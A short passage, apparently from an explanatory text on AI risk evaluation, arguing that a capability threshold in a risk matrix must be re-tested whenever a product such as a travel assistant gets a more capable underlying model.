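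This combination still needs a line between low and high ability, and putting a system on the wrong side of it has serious consequences. If a developer puts a more capable model inside the travel assistant and changes nothing else, the assistant moves into the most dangerous cell. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the ability test whenever the underlying model changes, even if the product keeps its name.
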